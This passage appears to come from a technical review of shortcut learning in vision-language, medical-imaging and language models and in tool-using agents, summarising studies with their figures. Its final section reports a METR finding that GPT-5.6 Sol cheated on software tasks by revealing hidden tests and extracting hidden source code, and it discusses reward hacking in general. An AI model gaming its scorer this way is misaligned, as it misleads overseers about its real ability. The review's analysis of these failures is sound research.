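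Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%, and two open models scored 37.9%, all below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that each question includes a wrong answer that GPT-4o had already chosen and that similar models are likely to choose too. GPT-4o had missed every question the first time and scored 15.3% on its second attempt.

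Fine-tuning greatly improved two of the open models. Yang and colleagues kept some types of shortcut out of the training data and used them for testing.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, new shortcuts | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original images with a misleading cue | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
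| Synthetic images with a misleading cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had been relying on shortcuts there too. Another explanation fits the results equally well. The most obvious answer is usually wrong in the synthetic training data, so a model could improve on new shortcuts by learning to reject obvious answers. Doing so would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Each test covered only about 25 original questions.

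Prompting helped less. Telling the models to describe and then ignore possible misleading features raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%, and the two open models reached 50.0% and 51.6%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 25.0% and did not improve the open models.

### Missed objects and hallucinated ones

SpurLens starts from objects instead of errors. For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it and filters out unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each remaining cue. Finally, a model looks at the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and answers whether the object is there. The measured effect of a cue is

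$$\text{gap}=\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{cue present})-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{cue absent}).$$

Hosseini and colleagues computed this gap separately for photographs with and without the object. A "yes" when the object is absent is a hallucination. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
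|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The problem also affects newer models such as Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. Its gaps were smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where its recognition fell by 13.8 points without the cue, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models.

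Each gap is for the worst cue found for an object, not a typical one, and choosing the largest gap favours chance differences. If a model recognised 90% of objects and none of 20 cues had any effect, the largest of the 20 gaps would still average about 8 points with 100 photographs at each end. Chance could therefore explain much of the recognition gaps, although Hosseini and colleagues report that their results differ clearly from a random baseline. The hallucination gaps are more convincing because they range from 6.5 to 19.2 points on COCO, whereas chance would produce a largest gap of only about 4 points if a model wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time.

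Photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, so comparing such photographs gives weaker evidence than a counterfactual test. To get closer to a counterfactual test, Hosseini and colleagues removed the image patches containing the object. On COCO, the three models tested still reported the object in 35% to 40% of images with a strong cue and about 15% of images without one. Images with patches removed are unlike anything in ordinary training data, which may explain why both rates are so high.

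None of five prompting strategies closed the gaps, even when the prompt named the strongest cue. Part of the problem arises before the language model is involved, in the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. Linear classifiers fitted to the output of one image encoder had an average gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset.

### Model size and training data

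Sarridis and colleagues tested whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. They collected 194 public CLIP-type models, which compare an image with several short descriptions and choose the best match. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and came from 16 families trained on 24 datasets. The researchers tested them zero-shot, meaning without further training on the test tasks.

ImageNet accuracy measured general ability. CelebA tested one shortcut (the link between gender and hair colour), and UrbanCars tested two (the background and a nearby object). The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

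| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

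Large models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size, drawn from 11 groups.

| Test | Average change with the larger model | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

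The evidence for their conclusion that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is weak. Individual changes ranged from −48.0 to +35.2 points, and many of the pairs compared share a model. The average also depends heavily on one line of models, SigLIP and SigLIP2, where the largest model did worse than the smallest in all five groups. In the other six groups, the largest did better in four, equally well in one and much worse in one. The data fit the view that scaling has no reliable benefit better than the view that it does harm.

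Results for the separate UrbanCars groups suggest why model size helps so little. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, and 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in these two groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models mainly get better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

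The role of data quality is less clear than that of data size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion image-caption pairs, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation, but DFNDR-2B also underwent a step called dataset reinforcement. Models trained on DFN-2B, which had the same filtering but no reinforcement, averaged only 62.8%, about the same as the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

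Filtering also had different effects on the two benchmarks. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models averaged 81.1% and the CommonPool-1B models averaged 52.7%. These averages cover different mixes of models, but Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better in seven matched groups that differed only in training data.

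Zero-shot results depend on the wording of the descriptions. With a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. As on Waterbirds, low worst-group accuracy alone does not prove that a model uses the background. The study does not cover models above 3.6 billion parameters or models that generate text, so its correlations may not hold for the much larger systems that answer questions about images.

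### When a larger model does worse

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 open models on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The models came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families and had between 1 billion and 241 billion parameters. "Inverse scaling" means that a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family.

The researchers compared each pair of models on each type of question, counting the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracting those that only the larger one got right. A difference of at least five counted as a case of inverse scaling. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In the largest case, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters solved 84.0% of a set of jigsaw problems, while a version with 30 billion solved only 60.0%. The larger version is a mixture-of-experts model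 that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but 193 of the 375 cases involved no models of this kind.

Many of the 375 cases of inverse scaling are small, and only 133 would be statistically significant on their own, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. When both models reasoned step by step, 96 cases remained and 101 reversed. Still, 13 types of question showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, which suggests that the problem is not unique to one developer's models.

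Saxena and colleagues don't show that shortcuts caused any of these errors. They hypothesize that larger models may be more prone to choosing plausible wrong answers, or that their training data may contain harmful biases. Three of them checked a sample of the errors by hand and judged 84% to be genuine mistakes rather than the result of faulty questions, but this check doesn't explain why the models made them. To identify a shortcut, they would need to change a suspected cue and see whether the larger model's answer changed more than the smaller one's.

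### The case for scale and broad pretraining

A large and varied dataset is more likely to include cows on beaches and hydrants in warehouses, so the background predicts the label less reliably during training. Larger models can also learn more of the features that identify an object in unusual surroundings. If both effects are strong, shortcuts should become less common as models and datasets grow, without anyone having to identify them.

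Much of the evidence suggests that larger models and broader pretraining help. In Saxena and colleagues' study, the larger model did better in 74.8% of comparisons. When they compared the smallest and largest models in three of the four families, inverse scaling appeared in just 9 of 666 comparisons. The fourth family, Molmo 2, has only two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and inverse scaling appeared in 20 of its 222 comparisons. The correlations with data size in Sarridis and colleagues' study also support broad pretraining, though not adding parameters alone. The best model on CelebA reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% with no training on the task, about as good as Group DRO with a shortcut label on every training image. However, Hosseini and colleagues consider CelebA and Waterbirds too easy for current multimodal models.

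*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares model sizes more directly. It contains 624 pairs of similar images, one ordinary and one misleading, with the same question for both. The misleading images include stools that look like mushrooms and objects that appear only in a mirror. The comparison uses four versions of Qwen2.5-VL that share the same image encoder but have language models of different sizes.

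| Model | Accuracy on misleading images | Relative drop from ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 41.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8% | 23.0% |
| People | 98.2% | 1.6% |

The smallest model's score is probably too low, because the benchmark excludes some of the pairs that it and another small model both answered correctly. But the 11-point rise from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters does not depend on that model and is good evidence that size helps with misleading images. Even so, GPT-5, the newest closed model tested in any of these studies, scored far below people.

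However, most errors on MVI-Bench may not come from shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model a description of each image written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy on misleading images rose to 53.9%, which suggests that it had often missed relevant details. In roughly 4% of cases, a model answered the misleading image correctly and the ordinary one incorrectly, which they attribute to spurious correlations. In one such case, a model reached the right number of books by counting a receipt as a book, and covering the receipt changed its answer. The 4% figure does not measure how often models use shortcuts, because a shortcut can also cause errors on misleading images or correct answers on ordinary ones.

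Scaling up is therefore a reasonable first step against a shortcut when varied data contain counterexamples to it. It is less promising when nearly all the available images share the same correlation, as can happen in specialised fields such as medicine.

### Chest X-rays

The pneumonia networks that learned to recognise hospitals come from an early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks trained at some sites worked at others. Later research found more possible shortcuts. *RoentMod* lists markers that reveal where a hospital took the image, signs of the patient's age, sex and size, and medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older adults, so a network can partly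 predict it from age.

Whether a network works on new X-rays can depend more on the machine than on the hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained a network to detect COVID-19 on images from two institutions and three manufacturers' devices. The network worked across institutions when their devices converted X-rays into image brightness in the same way, but not across devices that converted them differently. Collecting images from more hospitals may therefore not help much if they all use similar machines.

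Chest drains are a well-studied shortcut for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to remove the air around the lung, so drains often appear in images of patients already being treated. A network that relies on the drain is of little use for finding new cases. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tests for this shortcut in MedCLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on medical images, by fitting linear classifiers to the internal features of its frozen image encoder.

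AUROC measures performance as the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than one without it. An older network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. MedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without them.

The smaller gap does not prove that MedCLIP ignores drains. If every image in a comparison has a drain, detecting drains does not help separate sick patients from healthy ones, so a model that relies on drains can still have similar AUROCs in the two groups. The drain labels are also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images without pneumothorax and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

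Pedersen and colleagues' positive evidence for a shortcut is indirect. For images with pneumothorax, the classifiers became much more confident from the 13th of the encoder's 16 blocks onward. They interpret this rise as a sign that the classifiers rely on drains, because earlier experiments had found that small artificial cues, such as a red square, take effect in late layers. But confidence also rose for pneumothorax images without drains, so the late layers may be detecting the disease itself.

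The broadest multi-site comparison that Pedersen and colleagues describe, by Rafferty and Rajan, covers four large public chest X-ray collections. No network architecture was consistently robust when the test images came from a different collection, and dataset properties explained the failures better than network design did. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a test of six CLIP-based medical models, all of which did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

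Good accuracy at a new hospital does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a COVID-19 model tested at a single independent centre, and acknowledges that the researchers did not check for shortcuts directly, such as by covering the markers on the radiographs or everything outside the lungs.

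## Shortcuts in language models and tool-using agents

Counterfactual tests are easier to run on text than on X-rays, because a researcher can change one word and leave the rest alone. A well-documented shortcut in language models is the word-overlap rule on MNLI, where a model predicts that one sentence follows from another whenever the first reuses the second's words.

### Word overlap and what pretraining changed

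McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS challenge set to detect models' use of this rule and two narrower versions of it. A model using the first version assumes that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words within it, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the second assumes that a sentence implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so it wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The four models they trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on examples that fit these rules. On examples that contradict the rules, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

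MNLI's training data does little to discourage the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so about 11% of these pairs are counterexamples. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can classify them correctly with another shortcut. Without those 133 pairs, the share of counterexamples is under 6%.

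BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. But earlier tests had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling the subject from other nouns. BERT had therefore probably learned the core feature but underweighted it. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors.

Later pretrained models did better because they learned more from the few counterexamples in the training data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counts 727 counterexamples in MNLI, more than McCoy and colleagues found. Removing them from training clearly lowered accuracy on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples did not. When enough counterexamples were removed, most pretrained models did about as badly as models without pretraining.

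### Newer models without the cue

People now often give a language model a task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it on a dataset such as MNLI. The model may then never learn that dataset's correlations, but it can still use shortcuts it learned in earlier training.

*JustLogic* (2025) tests deduction by asking whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a short argument. Its construction left a shortcut, because statements that are true or false always reuse a proposition from the argument, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. A simple rule based on word overlap gets 71.8% of the 1,050 test questions right, more than GPT-4o does. The paper's current version, which includes GPT-5.5, therefore also scores the models on two sets of questions where overlap can't help.

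| Model | All questions | Answer is true or false | Overlap rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% |

GPT-5.5's score drops only slightly, so word overlap can explain at most a small part of it. The weaker models' scores drop more, but that doesn't prove they use the shortcut. About 35% of the questions have the answer "uncertain", so GPT-4o-mini's scores imply that it gets roughly 94% of those right. A model that answers "uncertain" whenever it can't follow the argument would produce the same pattern without comparing any words.

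*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes all the nouns or all the verbs from the test sentences and measures how much accuracy above chance remains. GPT-4o scores 81.5% on complete MNLI sentences, 48 points above chance, and keeps 56% of that margin without the nouns.

| Model | Complete MNLI | Advantage kept without nouns | Advantage kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 87.8% | 72% | 81% |
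| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

RoBERTa, the fine-tuned model, keeps the most on MNLI, as expected if it had learned regularities specific to that dataset. But on RTE, a similar task, it keeps only 19% without nouns, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test also can't show what the models use instead of the nouns, which could be a shortcut, a memorised test question or a word such as "not" that legitimately settles the answer.

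In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether hospital discharge summaries indicated each of 16 diseases, then changed only the word for the patient's gender and asked again. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. They chose diseases for which they consider gender irrelevant to diagnosis, so each change indicates an error.

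Sakib and colleagues report that they varied the gender in the prompt but left the note itself unchanged, which makes the size of the effect less certain. If a note refers to the patient as "he" while the prompt specifies a woman, the contradiction could change the output of a model that doesn't normally rely on gender. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the largest ones.

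### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A language model can also associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built this correlation into training data. They gave each type of fact from Wikipedia its own sequence of parts of speech, so that all sentences about countries, such as one saying that Paris is in France, followed one pattern and all sentences about genres followed another. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples.

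For testing, they reworded the prompts in five ways:

- Exact prompts repeat the training wording.
- Synonym prompts replace words but keep the pattern and meaning.
- Antonym prompts keep the pattern but reverse the meaning.
- Disfluent prompts fill the pattern with random words.
- Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the pattern.

They also put facts of one type into the sentence pattern of another, for example by asking about a country in a sentence built like those about genres. In the table, the first number is accuracy with the usual subject area and the second is accuracy after this switch.

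| Rewording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the exact and synonym prompts, accuracy fell by 0.41 to 0.54, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The models also gave the usual answer when antonyms reversed the meaning. However, accuracy was low when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough.

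The training data made the shortcut unusually useful. Each type of fact had only one pattern, so there were no minority examples. Shaib and colleagues also kept the wording neutral, saying only that two things are associated, so that it would not reveal the subject area. For example, a prompt that says Paris has an established relationship with something does not specify whether the answer should be a country or a continent. The pattern was the clearest indication in training of what to answer, so it was partly legitimate evidence. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes can learn such a link, but not how often ordinary training data produce one.

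Shaib and colleagues looked for the link in existing models using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates. On a sentiment task with synonym prompts, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 0.33. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

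Their grouping is also a problem. They assigned a template to the usual subject area if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and to another area if it had not. Suppose that subject area has no effect and that, in any wording, the model gets 95% of the easier half of the prompts right and 35% of the other half. Accuracy on synonym prompts would then be 79% in the first group and 39% in the second. Selection alone can therefore produce a gap of this size.

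### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Some language models solve arithmetic problems by combining rules that are each too weak to give the answer alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of individual units with values from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the correct answers.

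Many of these units respond to a recognisable pattern. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. Suppose one rule selects results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two together leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

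Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule type. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on others. The model still solved many of the problems where it applied because several other rules supported the same answer.

Problems that the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. The matching units together gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. The same kind of mechanism was present throughout the training of Pythia, a model whose developers published intermediate versions. Even in the earliest version that did arithmetic well, switching off the units that matched a problem greatly reduced accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that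 the model had used a different method before this one.

These rules are not necessarily shortcut features, because the remainder of a sum always follows from the numbers in it, unlike the background behind a bird. The mechanism is fragile mainly because the rules may not pick out a single answer for every pair of numbers. The result depends on categories that the researchers defined by eye, and on models that process a number such as 226 as one token. Models that process digits separately might use a procedure closer to written addition.

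Associations from earlier training can also interfere with arithmetic. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a 2025 study by de Leeuw and colleagues found that language models fell back on familiar meanings when they had to calculate with new symbols.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them notice that a cue is misleading. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes answers worse.

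In one task, a model predicts the grades of 500 students from their habits. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, while sleep and stress are much less useful. Given no examples, Claude Opus 4 made predictions that followed study time fairly closely when it answered without reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew.

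With larger reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 were noisy or flat. When the models chose their own reasoning length, most showed no clear trend. Adding 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt lowered every model's error and largely removed the shift towards sleep and stress.

Without examples, the models had none of the students' grades, so they could not have learned to rely on sleep from these data. Their initial predictions probably reflected a general idea that rest and low stress help students, which is reasonable but fits these data poorly. The examples provided evidence to correct that idea, much as new data can correct a shortcut learned in training.

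In another task, which is closer to shortcut learning, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. In one prompt, they described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often applied the complicated solution to the birthday paradox. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distracting text made the puzzle harder to recognise, which is good evidence that the familiar wording had caused the errors.

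More reasoning can therefore strengthen a misleading association, but it usually does not. On several standard arithmetic tests, the models remained accurate as their reasoning grew longer. Comparisons in which the models set the length of their own reasoning are hard to interpret, because a model may write more when it is already making errors.

### Reward models that ignore the image

Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A reward model assigns the reward, and it usually learns to do this from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can learn to produce the shortcut feature instead of better answers.

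Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found such shortcuts in reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset but 68.1% on examples from the other two.

The models' accuracy depended little on the images. Training and testing without images lowered accuracy on the training dataset by an average of only 1.2 points, and removing them only at test time lowered it by 2.8 points. In one dataset, POVID, the worse answers are correct answers with invented details added, so a reward model can learn that irrelevant description indicates a bad answer without using the image. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on new pairs from that dataset and as low as 47.8% on other datasets.

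Answer length explains only a small part of this. When Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs so that the better answer was longer half the time, models given no images remained nearly as accurate. The text must therefore contain other cues, which people may find hard to identify.

To reduce reliance on text, they trained a second reward model without images and gave more weight to the pairs it got wrong. This resembles Just Train Twice, but the helper model misses the core feature because it has no access to the image, not because its training was short. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The approach suits tasks where one part of the input contains the shortcut and another part is needed for the correct answer. It would not help if the misleading cue were in the image.

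### Needless searches by tool-using agents

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent a shortcut for choosing actions. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as web search or a program that runs Python code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual and 500 maths questions, rewarding only correct final answers. In each experiment, they added a cue to every factual question, such as a made-up web-index label that carried no information about whether a search was needed.

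They then asked maths questions with and without the cue. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not in the training data.

| Cue | Searches per question, with cue | Searches per question, without cue | Accuracy, with cue | Accuracy, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| "Reference" label | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
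| Instruction on answer format | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, so a test that checks only final answers could easily miss the shortcut. The answer-format instruction raised the search rate less but lowered accuracy more. Before training, agents almost never searched on these questions, even with a cue.

In separate runs, Yang and colleagues added cues suggesting Python code to the maths questions, but these had little effect. On the main factual test set, two of the three cues raised the use of Python by less than one point. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents had learned, since accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed at 45% to 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to success more often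 than the alternatives, so if using Python brought no improvement, training would have done little to link it to a cue.

The agents had to learn the task, but the cue also had to suggest the tool. Even though the agents had learned to search, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when the researchers added code-related cues to the factual questions. The agents learned only one of the two tasks well in these experiments, so something else about searching or factual questions could account for part of the difference. Each result also comes from a single run of 30 training steps.

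The cue's effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When 80% or more of the examples with the answer-format cue were factual questions, the cue raised searches on the two maths sets by 8 to 22 points. At 70% or less, the increase was at most about 2 points. This resembles the parity experiments, where learning time rose sharply above a majority share of 80%, although single runs are not enough to locate a threshold precisely.

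Yang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The effect of the cues fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on maths did not fall. This method works without knowledge of the cue, but the judge must be able to tell when a tool is needed. The results cover only maths questions, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so they do not show whether the agents still searched whenever a factual question required it.

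An agent that stores past experiences and retrieves them later can also pick up a misleading association without further training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems with three language models. With one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the memory system A-Mem raised accuracy on household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also raised the share of decisions based on spurious patterns from 7–16% to 33–62%, depending on the type of pattern. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because an agent without stored memories can't be misled by them.

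### When a model exploits the scorer

An agent may also get a high score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to raise the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this on software tasks. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

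The model's measured ability depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

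Shortcut learning and cheating both produce a score that overstates how well a model does the intended task. A shortcut feature misleads the model about the right answer or action, but a model can exploit a scorer without being misled. It may correctly identify the intended task and still look for the hidden tests because finding them is an easier way to pass. Yang and colleagues' definition of tool shortcuts separates the two cases because it requires the cue to make the agent choose a tool that brings no advantage, whereas a successful exploit raises the score.

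Researchers can detect a shortcut with a counterfactual test of the suspected cue. To test for an exploit, they can close the loophole and see whether the model solves the task as intended. If it does, its earlier high score did not depend on a shortcut feature. If it fails, it may lack the necessary ability, but the failure would not prove that it had relied on a misleading cue.

Shortcut learning and reward hacking can occur together. A reward model that prefers answers without irrelevant description relies on a shortcut, and a language model that learns to write such answers exploits it. An agent might also learn in training that a certain kind of file usually reveals the answer, and then search for such files where they are useless. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, but its results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was responding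 to a superficial cue or to a real opportunity.
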